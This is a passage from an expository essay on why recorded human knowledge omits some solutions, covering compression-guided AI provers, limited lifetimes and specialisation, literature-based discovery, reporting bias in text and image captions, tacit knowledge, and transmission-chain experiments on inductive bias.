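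If this is right, any prover with limited time would need to prefer compressible mathematics, so the preference is more than a quirk of human working memory. The incompressible theorems missing from the record would then be of little use to a machine either. Compressible mathematics that people haven't reached could matter more, but the compression thesis gives no estimate of how much there is. Barkeshli and colleagues expect different provers to find different concepts useful. They also think many features of human mathematics may be accidents of history, as in biological evolution.

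### Steering provers by compression

Aksenov and colleagues propose that AI provers use compression as a guide to which mathematics is interesting. Barkeshli and colleagues repeat the proposal, but this is not independent support because the mathematician Michael Freedman co-wrote both papers.

One of the two basic scores is an element's expanded length divided by its written length, which is high where names save a lot of writing. The other is the written length of a proof divided by the written length of its statement. Fermat's Last Theorem should score high on the second because it has a one-line statement and a very long proof.

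Both measures give high scores to some uninteresting results. One Mathlib entry has seven tokens and expands to about 10⁴⁸ terms, so it scores about 10⁴⁷ on the first measure, but it is only an abbreviation that invokes deeper results. The second measure can give a high score to the theorem that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. The statement can be short even when k is enormous, while the proof must be at least roughly √k symbols long. Aksenov and colleagues regard such theorems as curiosities.

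To correct for this, they borrow from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. They model a reader who usually follows a random reference from the current element to one it depends on, but sometimes jumps to another element, more often a high-scoring one. The elements this reader visits most often rank highest, so a modest lemma can score well if many valuable theorems depend on it. Because every chain of references ends in basic terms, the balance between following and jumping needs tuning, or the ranking will favour the same kind of infrastructure that Li and colleagues found at the top of their citation counts. Aksenov and colleagues haven't yet compared any of these scores with mathematicians' own judgements.

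Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a theorem could also matter because it connects two fields, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did, because it is useful in science, or because mathematicians happen to care about it at the time. They add that a theorem may be central to what people know now but unremarkable in formal mathematics as a whole.

For a prover meant to go beyond recorded mathematics, a more serious problem is that the scores depend on existing definitions. Mathlib's concept of a filter, for example, lets one theorem cover many kinds of limit. Without it, each kind would need its own version, and the area would look less compressible. An area whose key concept nobody has defined would score badly for the same reason, so a prover following the scores would tend to stay near mathematics that people have already organised. Aksenov and colleagues partly intend this, since they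 want provers to stay close to human mathematics, but they also say that an exploring prover would have to propose new definitions as it went.

Finding those definitions takes a long time. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate that the time needed to find a reusable pattern of size c in a library of size N grows like N·bᶜ, where b is again the effective number of choices. A prover can therefore find small patterns much faster than large ones, and the fastest way for it to reach a large concept is to build it from smaller ones that already have names.

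## Limited lifetimes

An 80-year life has fewer than half a million waking hours, and the number a person has left affects which solutions are worth trying. Griffiths points out that information is worth more to someone who will have more chances to use it, so people should explore less as they get older. Suppose a new method has a one-in-four chance of saving two hours on every job, and testing it takes 20 hours. The expected saving is half an hour per job, so the trial pays off only for someone with more than 40 jobs ahead. A person with 30 jobs left is better off keeping the old method, even though a successful trial might help everyone else. People are therefore less likely to try methods that take a long time to test, especially near the end of their careers, when they often know the most about the problem.

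People also have to spend part of their lives learning what earlier generations found.

### A ceiling on inherited knowledge

Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, modelled what happens when this learning takes up more and more of a life. Each person in his simulation has 1,000 units of effort. Knowledge comes in levels that people must learn in order. Each level has 100 possible solutions, of which roughly half are useless and a few are very good. Newcomers first copy what the previous generation knew, which takes 5 units per level. They then use any remaining effort to guess solutions to the next levels, at 10 units per guess.

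The first generation has nothing to copy, so each person can make 100 guesses and gets through about 50 levels. The second generation uses 250 units to copy those levels and has 750 left, enough for about 37 more. Each generation after that copies more and adds less. At 199 levels, copying takes 995 units, and the remaining 5 are too few for a guess, so progress stops.

A larger population raises the quality of the solutions but not this limit on the number of levels. When newcomers copy the best available solution at each level, adding people stops helping at a population of about 100, because in a group that size somebody has usually found the best of the 100 options. When newcomers instead copy everything from the most successful person, they also copy that person's poor solutions. Later levels build on these, and nobody in the model can go back and replace them.

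Mesoudi also ran a version in which learning and guessing take less effort as knowledge grows, to represent better instruments and inventions such as printing. Knowledge then grows slowly at first, speeds up, and levels off at a higher ceiling. It still levels off because he assumes that each level always takes at least one unit of effort.

The model assumes that learners have to retrace history. Mesoudi found that British students meet mathematical ideas in roughly the order people discovered them, and that even master's students learn nothing first discovered after about 1900. But teachers leave out detours such as the Babylonian base-60 system, and a mathematician can use a theorem without studying its proof. Both make old knowledge easier to learn than it was to discover.

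A more serious limitation, according to Mesoudi, is that the model has only one line of knowledge. Real populations have many, which people can divide among themselves. Each person can still learn only so much, but the population can keep learning by specialising. The difficulty is then combining what different specialists know.

### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) examined 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999 for signs of longer training and narrower expertise among inventors. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch technical fields between patents, by about 6% per decade. The age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade.

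The age result is the weakest of the three. Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they were not a random sample. To be fairly sure that a patent was someone's first, he also counted only people who first appeared after 1985 and were between 25 and 35 at the time.

Jones then compared fields by how much earlier work lay behind their patents, counting the patents each one cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Fields that built on more earlier work had larger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet the average age at first invention was about 29 in nearly every field. Jones explains this by arguing that people avoid a field that takes longer to learn unless it pays better, so training times even out and fields with more to learn split into narrower specialities.

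Teams could also have grown because travel and communication became cheaper. The collapse of the Soviet Union allowed a more direct test, because it suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to decades of Soviet work. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis found that teams then grew more in areas of mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strong than in areas where they had been weak. Many Soviet mathematicians also emigrated at that time, so some of the growth may have come from new colleagues rather than new knowledge.

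Major achievements are coming later too. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that innovators are productive for a shrinking part of their lives. Mesoudi reports Jones's estimate that the peak age for a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000, while the decline after 40 stayed the same. The lost years were at the start of the career, when people were still in training.

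This should bias the record as a whole towards solutions that fit inside one speciality. A team can find solutions that span several, but only if somebody realises which specialists to bring together.

### When an eminent scientist dies

The end of a career can also affect which solutions people look for. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61.

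Azoulay and colleagues started from the papers each scientist had led in the last five years of life. For each paper, they used an algorithm from the medical database PubMed to find articles with similar content, and they treated those articles as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields. For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields in the same way around living scientists of similar age, starting from papers that matched on journal, year, number of authors and citations.

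After a scientist died, papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, which offset the fall within five years. The rise was concentrated in influential work. Non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations increased by about 38%, while those in the bottom three quarters showed no clear change. Newcomers to the subfield worked on its central topics, but the growth came from papers that cited no work within it.

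Other approaches to these problems were available, but people capable of trying them mostly stayed away while the field's leading scientist was alive. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that leading scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to keep others out. They think the prospect of challenging a leading scientist was enough of a deterrent. Where the scientist's close collaborators controlled funding or publication, fewer outsiders entered even after that scientist died.

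Some of the newcomers would presumably have published elsewhere, so science as a whole may gain less than these subfields do. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to fields organised differently from the life sciences. Still, the result suggests that longer careers would have mixed effects. Scientists would have more time to learn and explore, but established ones would also discourage outsiders for longer.

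### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. He reached this idea by combining two sets of papers that nobody had connected. One set linked the disease to thick blood, clumping platelets and over-reactive blood vessels, and the other reported that fish oil improved all three.

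*Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) describes the general pattern. If some papers link A to B and others link B to C, but none link A to C, A may affect C. Swanson, quoted in *LLM4SR* (2025), called such knowledge "public, yet undiscovered".

Limited lifetimes make such gaps unavoidable. Someone who read one article an hour, eight hours a day, every day for 50 years would finish 146,000, less than 1% of the 17.3 million biomedical articles that Azoulay and colleagues used to rank citations.

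A computer can find the connection in article titles alone. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) describes a program that compares 4,554 words and two-word phrases from titles about Raynaud's with 1,059 from titles about fish oil, excluding articles that belong to both groups. The two sets have 27 terms in common, including "blood viscosity", "platelet aggregation" and "vascular reactivity". But the researchers had told the program which two subjects to compare. Given only Raynaud's, it would have had to pick out fish oil from everything else that affects blood. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that most possible paths between concepts in a large literature are scientifically meaningless, and that only experiments can establish which are correct.

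In this case, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from 31 to 47 minutes in the fish-oil group. The benefit appeared only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease. The trial was small, and the researchers may have reached the idea independently, since they justify it by fish oil's known effects on blood vessels.

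The case shows that a solution can be missing from the record in two ways. If nobody had ever written about greasing the thread that holds a sapphire crystal, combining published papers would probably not have supplied that detail. The fish-oil hypothesis was also missing, but a corpus from 1985 would have contained both halves of it, and a reader could have reached the conclusion by combining them. It would still have been a hypothesis to test, because the record contained no evidence that the treatment worked.

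### Asking language models to join the parts

A model has an advantage here because its training can include both sets of papers, but it may still fail to connect the facts in them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of three small models on 20 two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. The models got almost every separate fact right but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. They often stopped halfway, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

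*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which a model retrieved the intermediate fact correctly but often failed to use it in its later layers. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), models can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, but they need a great deal of training data. Writing out the steps makes combining facts easier, but it would not have been enough for Swanson's problem, because nobody had yet asked whether fish oil might help with Raynaud's.

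In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to research. They gave models summaries of two papers and asked for the main idea of a later paper that built on both. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real idea. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of two doctoral students on a sample of 60 answers.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, so its ideas were usually on the right topic but missed the main contribution. The much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. He-Yueya and colleagues then trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for ideas similar to the published ones, and its score rose to 34% above Gemini 3 Pro's.

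The task leaves out the hardest part of what Swanson did, which was finding the two papers to combine, because the researchers supply them. They had a model read the later paper and pick the two earlier papers that it drew on most. The scoring also favours the idea that people published. He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one of many ideas that could follow from the same two papers, yet an equally good alternative would get a low score. Training on that score teaches a model which combinations researchers tend to make, and may discourage the ones they overlook.

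### Ruling out recall

Swanson's case no longer works as a test because so many articles describe it that a model could have memorized the answer. Newer tests have a similar problem. He-Yueya and colleagues trained their model on papers published before July 2023 and tested it on later ones, but that cutoff applied only to their own training. The models they compared came out in 2025, and their pretraining data could have included many of the test papers.

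The usual precaution is to test a model on papers newer than the model. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) uses the model's release date as the cutoff because the end date of its training data, which is necessarily earlier, wasn't known. The paper notes that the model could still have picked up a paper's idea from an earlier preprint or another source.

Researchers can also ask a model whether it recognises the test papers. *IdeaScientist* (2026) gave five models the titles of ten recent papers, and none of the models recognised any. Ten is a small sample, so a model that could recognise a quarter of all the test papers would still have about a 6% chance of recognising none of the ten. *IdeaScientist* lists remaining contamination as a limitation.

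Another check compares a model's results before and after its stated training cutoff. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), GPT-4.1 had a success rate of 74.4% on earlier periods, which it might have seen in training, and 72.8% on later ones. The periods also differed in how many papers they contained and perhaps in difficulty, so despite the similar rates, the researchers do not claim that their test is free of contamination.

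The text of a question can also reveal its answer. *Before the Action* (2026) describes a benchmark that removes experts' conclusions from documents such as accident investigations, then uses a second program to check whether the remaining text gives the answer away. Neither step addresses answers the model memorized during training.

A more thorough approach is to train a model only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, and notes that telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge doesn't work reliably. Modern information can still get into the training data. Talkie's developers avoided the newest AI tools for reading scanned pages because those tools sometimes insert it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks that uses questions about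 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff suggests that later text got in.

Researchers could test a model of this kind on Swanson's problem if its training text stopped at 1985 and included the medical journals. To match what he did, they would have to ask about Raynaud's without mentioning fish oil.

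## What people leave unsaid

Communication is the third of Griffiths's limits. Speaking and writing take time, so people leave out what they expect their audience to fill in. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described this as a rule of cooperative conversation, the *maxim of quantity*, under which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

Stating the obvious changes what listeners understand. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) gives the example of someone who says that Mary went to a restaurant and adds, "She ate there!" The remark leads listeners to suspect that Mary doesn't usually eat at restaurants. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, tested such remarks on 575 people and found that emphasis, such as "And hey, guess what", encourages these inferences. A writer who stated everything obvious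 would therefore bore readers and also mislead them about what is usual.

### Why the unusual gets mentioned

*Reporting bias* is the gap between how often something happens and how often people mention it. It follows from the maxim of quantity. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so likely events tell the listener little. Suppose nine bananas in ten are yellow and one is green. "Yellow" then carries 0.15 bits and "green" carries 3.32. If the chance of mentioning a banana's colour is proportional to the information it carries, the selection formula gives green a share of

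(0.1 × 3.32) / (0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15) ≈ 71%

of all mentions, although only 10% of bananas are green. The proportions are invented, but the direction is right. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, note that "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books.

The more likely something is to be true, the less information people convey by saying it, so they may never mention something that is always true. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) gives the example of breathing nitrogen, which everyone does all the time because it makes up most of the air, but which may not appear in a corpus at all.

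People have to care about a fact to mention it, even when it is informative. A scratch on the left bicep is unusual, but almost nobody writes about one.

### Murder and breathing

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme looked for this bias in counts from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. The text mentioned people's eyes about 390 times as often as their spleens.

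Single words are a crude measure of events, since "murdered" also appears in novels and people can describe breathing in other ways. Gordon and Van Durme have a better comparison in transport, where official figures exist. In the United States in 2006 there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 aeroplane crashes, counting any event that damaged the plane. The web text mentioned motorcycle crashes 269,158 times and plane crashes 603,933 times. Relative to the number of crashes, that is about 2,700 times as much attention for planes. (The text also covers other countries and years, so the ratio is only rough.)

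A program that assumes things happen as often as people mention them will draw false conclusions. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that period in its database were.

Obvious facts do leave indirect traces in text, and Gordon and Van Durme list several. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A writer who remarks that one tree had no branches implies that most trees have them. A learner that uses these clues could recover much of what people don't state directly.

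### Text-only models

Early language models mostly failed to correct for what people leave unsaid. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that the colours these models associated with objects matched the biased text more closely than they matched human perception. For objects with one typical colour, the models exaggerated the bias by 5.23% on average.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with larger models. They asked for the typical colour of 521 objects, 198 of which have only one, such as carrots. For those 198, picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in books gives the right answer 43.9% of the time. GPT-2 scored 40.4%. Given five worked examples, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 19.7% and the largest 82.3%, while Google's PaLM reached 80.8%. As the models grew, their answers moved closer to human judgements. Agreement between their answers and the word counts from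 books rose and then declined for GPT-3, and fell throughout for PaLM.

One possible explanation is that large models learned that people use "most" when describing what is typical, and the question asked about "most" carrots. The models may also have memorised longer passages that state the colour outright. Either way, the bias in simple word pairs no longer determined the answer. These models date from 2022 or earlier.

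People who learn about colour through language face a similar problem. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that what sighted people say gives inadequate information about colour, and that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals are consistent with this.

The evidence on newer models concerns events and is harder to interpret. Chi and colleagues asked people and models how likely various follow-ups to an everyday event were, such as whether someone who thanks their boss means it or is in tears. They scored the models' agreement with people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 28 combinations of model and method they tested, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned on scored above 0.4 for both typical and unusual follow-ups. Reporting bias would make models rate obvious events too low and striking ones too high, but an agreement score doesn't show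 the direction of the errors. Some of the models had also trained on images.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared the probabilities that 35 pretrained models gave to pairs of sentences. In the hardest pairs, one sentence was possible but odd ("the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer") and the other was impossible but used a related word ("by the brake"). Every model preferred the impossible sentence at least half the time, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones. The models failed to separate word association from knowledge of the world, which would also make reporting bias harder to correct. But these probabilities estimate what someone would write, and a model may answer correctly when asked directly which event is possible.

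Large text-only models have mostly overcome reporting bias for a simple property like colour, but it is still unclear whether they have done so for everyday events.

### What captions leave out

Models that learn from captioned images can see that a banana is yellow, but they still depend on captions to connect words with what is in the picture. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that captions leave out four things that such models need:

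- Spatial relations: people write "a cat and a dog" because "a cat left of a dog" gives the position undue importance and raises the question of whose left.
- Counts: "a group of cats" is less work than counting six, and few readers need the number.
- Negation: nobody looking at a dog and a cat writes that there are no parrots.
- Time: a caption of a boy throwing a ball doesn't add that the ball will come down.

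Researchers searched the data behind three families of open models for keywords such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. They then read 100 matches for each kind of reasoning in each collection to account for false matches such as "jeans under $25", where "under" doesn't describe a position. In LAION, which has about two billion captions from the web, an estimated 0.1% of captions expressed a spatial relation, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% a relation in time and 1.7% a count. By comparison, the word "black" appeared in 3.2%. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the keyword list was short and left out "on", which usually doesn't describe position.

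Kamath and colleagues then gave models images with a choice of captions to test spatial relations, time, counting and negation. Humans scored 100% on all four tests. OpenCLIP models, which learn from LAION by matching images to captions, scored 26% to 31% on spatial relations, where guessing gives 25%, and 52% to 59% on time, where guessing gives 50%. They did better on counting, at 43% to 64%, although the counting images came from LAION. On negation they scored about 12%, half of what guessing would give. Three of the four captions wrongly denied something visible in the image, such as "not red" for a red car, and the models ignored the "not" and chose one of those.

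More data and larger models helped little. Across 32 OpenCLIP models, scores on spatial relations and time did not improve with scale. Negation improved very slightly, and its error rate was still around 87%. Counting did improve, but so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding translated captions from other languages raised the negation score by four points and lowered the other three scores, even though people from different cultures describe different features of an image.

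Reporting bias may not be the only reason scale failed here. A matching model only has to pick the right caption from those in its batch, and it can usually do that from the main objects alone. As Kamath and colleagues acknowledge, such a model can ignore words like "left of" even when the captions include them.

Models that generate text did better. Qwen2-VL, with only seven billion parameters, scored 98.3% on spatial relations and 56.1% on negation. OpenAI's o1 scored at least 97% on spatial relations and time, 88.2% on counting and 64.7% on negation. These models date from 2024, and their developers have not fully disclosed the training data, so they may have deliberately added the missing information. The evidence therefore supports the title's claim best for models scaled up on ordinary web captions.

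A small experiment provides the most direct evidence that people could supply this information. Kamath and colleagues asked paid annotators to caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions, three of them from existing datasets. COCO's instructions call for none of the four kinds of information, while those for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo call for counts and positions. The fourth set called for all four kinds. The table gives the percentage of captions that included each kind.

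| | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | All four requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Annotators mostly supplied only what the instructions asked for, and requiring longer captions did not fully change this. When annotators had to write at least 50 words under COCO's instructions, spatial relations and counts became about twice as common, but none of the 50 captions included a negation or a relation in time.

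Using another model to write the captions doesn't avoid the problem either. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text. Keywords for counting appeared in 12.4% of that training data, but only 6% expressed a count visible in the image, partly because GPT-4 often got counts and positions wrong.

Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to build a full training set with their instructions, so they trained an existing model further on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data, 6.9% of which involved counting. The extra examples came from a set of counting questions, so some of the gain may have come from practice at answering such questions.

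### Skills people cannot describe

Annotators can count cats when asked, but asking is much less useful for what the philosopher Michael Polanyi named *tacit knowledge*, which people can use but can't fully put into words. To turn a bicycle left, for example, a rider first turns the handlebar slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left, and then steers into the lean. When Wilbur Wright, who built bicycles before aeroplanes, asked dozens of cyclists how they turned left, none got it entirely right at first, and nearly all said that they turned the handlebar to the left.

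These cyclists had the skill but described it incorrectly. A corpus built from such answers would contain many confident descriptions of a method that riders don't use. That may be worse than having no descriptions, because the most common answer would be wrong.

Gordon and Van Durme suggest that some knowledge goes unstated because people learn it by handling things before they can speak. For example, they learn that solid objects keep their shape and that nobody can grab what is out of reach. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that programs could learn from video about everyday actions that people seldom mention, such as blinking and breathing. Video would also show the cyclist's hands and the greasing of Collins's sapphire thread, but not how hard the hands push or how much grease is right. A robot could learn such skills by practising, as people do, without a description.

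### Missing reasoning

Writers also leave out reasoning they could have described. A standard exercise in calculus is to prove that x² approaches 4 as x approaches 2. For any margin ε, the proof has to give a distance δ such that x² is within ε of 4 whenever x is within δ of 2. A textbook answer may begin by setting δ to the smaller of 1 and ε/5. The author found the 5 by working backwards from x² − 4 = (x − 2)(x + 2), where x + 2 is less than 5 when x is within 1 of 2. A model trained on the finished proof has to predict the 5 before reaching any text that explains it.

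Papers and programs have the same gap. A program's final version doesn't contain the designs that its author tried and deleted, and a recipe for making a chemical may skip steps that a trained chemist would know. (Journals also leave out whole studies that found no effect.)

Researchers have begun to add the reasoning that writers leave out. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat a web page as the compressed result of longer thought. They had GPT-4o-mini write out the thoughts that might lie behind mathematical web text, then trained a one-billion-parameter model on both the text and the thoughts. It solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 5.7% after training on the same amount of raw text.

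Some of that gain could have come from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge of mathematics, so Ruan and colleagues also had the small model write the thoughts itself. It proposed several for each passage, and the method favoured those that made the passage easier to predict. The model then trained on the results and repeated the process. It improved over at least three rounds and did better than models trained on raw text, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on a stronger teacher.

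*Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), applies a similar idea to pretraining in general. An existing model writes an explanation to go with each document. Wang and colleagues report that this made training about three times as data-efficient, and that a three-billion-parameter model improved by more than 10% on several reasoning tests.

Both methods produce reasoning that could have led to the text, written by a model that has already seen the text. This may be enough to teach a model to reach the same result, but it is a poor replacement for the author's abandoned attempts, some of which may have been the beginnings of other solutions. A model that explains a published proof will tend to justify that proof's approach, so training on its explanations could strengthen the preference for published methods. The recordings of people at work that Mineault and colleagues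 proposed in 2026 would capture some real attempts, but 500 hours is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

### The form of language

Limits on communication may also have shaped language itself. Listeners hear words one after another and can't hold much of the raw sound in memory. *A commentary on "The now-or-never bottleneck"* (2015) discusses Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater's theory that the brain must therefore compress what it hears as quickly as possible. This would explain why related words tend to appear close together.

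Richard Futrell and Michael Hahn made this idea precise in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* (2025). They used *predictive information*, which *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) describes as how much the past of a text helps predict its future. To predict as well as possible, a listener has to remember at least that much about what came before, so a language with low predictive information demands less memory.

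An example shows why this favours words with stable meanings. Suppose that three-quarters of objects are small and the rest large, and that, independently, three-quarters are plain and the rest striped. If the first syllable of a name gives the size and the second gives the pattern, the first syllable doesn't help predict the second, so the predictive information between them is zero. If we swap the names for large plain objects and large striped ones, the second syllable means one thing after "small" and the opposite after "large", and the predictive information rises to 0.14 bits. The names are the same length as before, but the listener has more to remember.

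Word order similarly affects how much a listener has to remember. Suppose there are two nouns, each with an adjective that must match its gender, and each noun is independently masculine or feminine with equal probability. If each adjective immediately follows its noun, the listener has to remember one bit about gender between the first and second words, none between the second and third, and one between the third and fourth. If both nouns come first, the amounts are one, two and one, which doubles the total from two bits to four.

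In simulations, Futrell and Hahn found that codes with low predictive information split messages into roughly independent features and expressed each feature in one place, much as words and phrases do. They also compared real languages with artificial alternatives, such as versions with the sounds of each word rearranged by a fixed rule. The real languages had lower predictive information in their sounds, word forms, word order and word meanings. *The Min-Max theory of language behavior* (2026) cites related work to argue that grammars make prediction from one word to the next manageable.

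The comparison shows that languages have this property, but not that memory limits caused it. A language with regular parts is also easier to learn, which could have produced much of the same structure.

If the theory is right, language works best for describing things that divide into nearly independent parts, so solutions whose parts all depend on each other are even harder to write down. Writers can record these solutions in diagrams, equations or code instead, but a corpus limited to prose would miss some of them.

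## Cultural transmission and social norms

When a description leaves something out, the person learning from it has to guess, and people tend to guess whatever seems natural to them. If each learner then teaches the next, the guesses can add up. Psychologists study this with a *transmission chain*, an experiment in which each participant starts from what the previous one passed on, as in the game of telephone. Griffiths, Kalish and Lewandowsky (2008), in *Theoretical and empirical evidence for the impact of inductive biases*, reviewed such chains and found that their results generally depend on the learners' inductive biases.

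If people only copy, nothing corrects those biases. But people with a practical problem can also test and improve what they inherit, which might cancel the biases. In *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, Thompson and Griffiths (2021) worked out when this would happen and ran an experiment to check.

### Where a chain comes to rest

Their model describes a design by a number, such as the width of an arrowhead. Each person sees the previous person's design imperfectly, reconstructs it, and then improves it a little by trial and error. On average, the design changes from one person to the next by

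θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = αc(θ* − θₜ) + λ(μ − θₜ)

Here θₜ is the design that person t passes on, θ* is the best possible design, and μ is the average design people would expect before seeing an example. The score falls quadratically with distance from θ*, and the curvature c measures how sharply. The innovation rate α is how far people move in response to a given slope.

The last symbol, λ, is the strength of the pull towards μ. It equals σ²/(σ² + δ²), where σ² is the variance of people's errors in perceiving the inherited design and δ² is the variance of their expectations. The pull is stronger when people see the design less accurately or have firmer expectations of what it should look like.

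Apart from random variation, the chain stops moving when improvement and pull cancel out, which happens when αc(θ* − θ) = λ(θ − μ). Solving for θ gives

θ = μ + b(θ* − μ), where b = αc/(αc + λ)

So the chain settles at a fraction b of the way from the expected design to the best one. If αc is 0.1 and λ is 0.2, b is one third. Each generation then removes 30% of the remaining distance to this resting point, leaving less than 3% after ten generations. The starting design therefore makes no difference in the long run, and generations after the tenth change almost nothing.

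The bias lowers the score most at intermediate values of the curvature c. At the resting point, the score is ½c(1 − b)²(θ* − μ)² below the maximum. This loss is small when c is small, because mistakes barely affect the score, and small when c is large, because people correct mistakes that affect it a lot. For a given α and λ, the loss is largest when αc = λ and the chain stops halfway between μ and θ*.

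In this model, perfect copying removes the bias, since λ is zero when σ² is zero. The bias should therefore matter little for a length written down in millimetres, and much more for something like the grease on Collins's thread, which each experimenter has to judge anew.

### Virtual arrowheads

Thompson and Griffiths tested the model on 1,250 people recruited online in the United States. To estimate μ, they asked 250 participants to look at an arrowhead for three seconds and rebuild it from memory, using sliders that set its width and length between 50 and 150 pixels. The next person in the chain then saw the result. These participants could not test anything, so α was zero and the chains should have settled at μ. The average arrowhead was 103.2 pixels wide and 107.5 pixels long.

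The other 1,000 people also rebuilt an arrowhead from memory, but then tried four variations on it and saw how many calories each would earn on a virtual hunt. They then submitted a final design, which went to the next person in the chain. There were four environments, with 25 chains of ten people in each. Each environment had a different best design, which always earned 1,000 calories.

| Best design (width × length) | Distance from expected width | Distance from expected length | Mean score |
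|---|---|---|---|
| 115 × 115 | 11.8 | 7.5 | 950 |
| 75 × 115 | 28.2 | 7.5 | 934 |
| 115 × 75 | 11.8 | 32.5 | 883 |
| 75 × 75 | 28.2 | 32.5 | 856 |

Scores were lower where the best design was further from the one people expected, although the difference between the last two environments was not statistically significant. Scores did not clearly improve after the third generation.

Thompson and Griffiths then fitted their formula to the designs and got coefficients of 0.33 for width and 0.34 for length. The paper describes these as multiplying the expected design minus the best one, but positive coefficients would then mean that people moved away from the best design. An earlier version of the study, *Inductive Biases Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Thompson and Griffiths, 2019), uses the best design minus the expected one. That version makes sense, and it means the coefficient is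 b. The chains covered about a third of the distance from the expected design to the best one, or 42% in the 2019 experiment.

In the hardest environment, the formula gives a width of 103.2 + 0.33 × (75 − 103.2), or about 94 pixels, and a length of 107.5 + 0.34 × (75 − 107.5), or about 96. Both should have been 75. An arrowhead of that size would earn about 940 calories, but the actual mean was 856. Individual designs also varied a lot around the average, which lowered the mean further because the score falls with the square of the error. The bias people shared therefore explains less than half of the calories they lost.

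Thompson and Griffiths simulated chains of people with no bias, who each tried four random variations and passed on the best. These chains approached the best design in all four environments, so the task itself doesn't seem to have been the obstacle.

It is less clear that the pull came from people's ideas about arrowheads. The expected design was close to the middle of the sliders' range, and people who forget a size may drift towards the middle of the range they are given. The sliders started at random positions, so moving them too little would also pull designs towards the middle on average. However, the 2019 experiment gave a larger expected arrowhead, 111 by 118 pixels, which is harder to explain this way. The model only requires people to share a pull, whatever its source. It also assumes one smooth hill and one predecessor per person, and Thompson and Griffiths don't know whether letting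 people choose among predecessors would weaken or strengthen the bias.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an experiment in which an algorithm gave people accurate solutions that clashed with human biases. People could quickly lose these solutions as they passed them to each other, unless they saw the algorithm's version again.

### Matching colours

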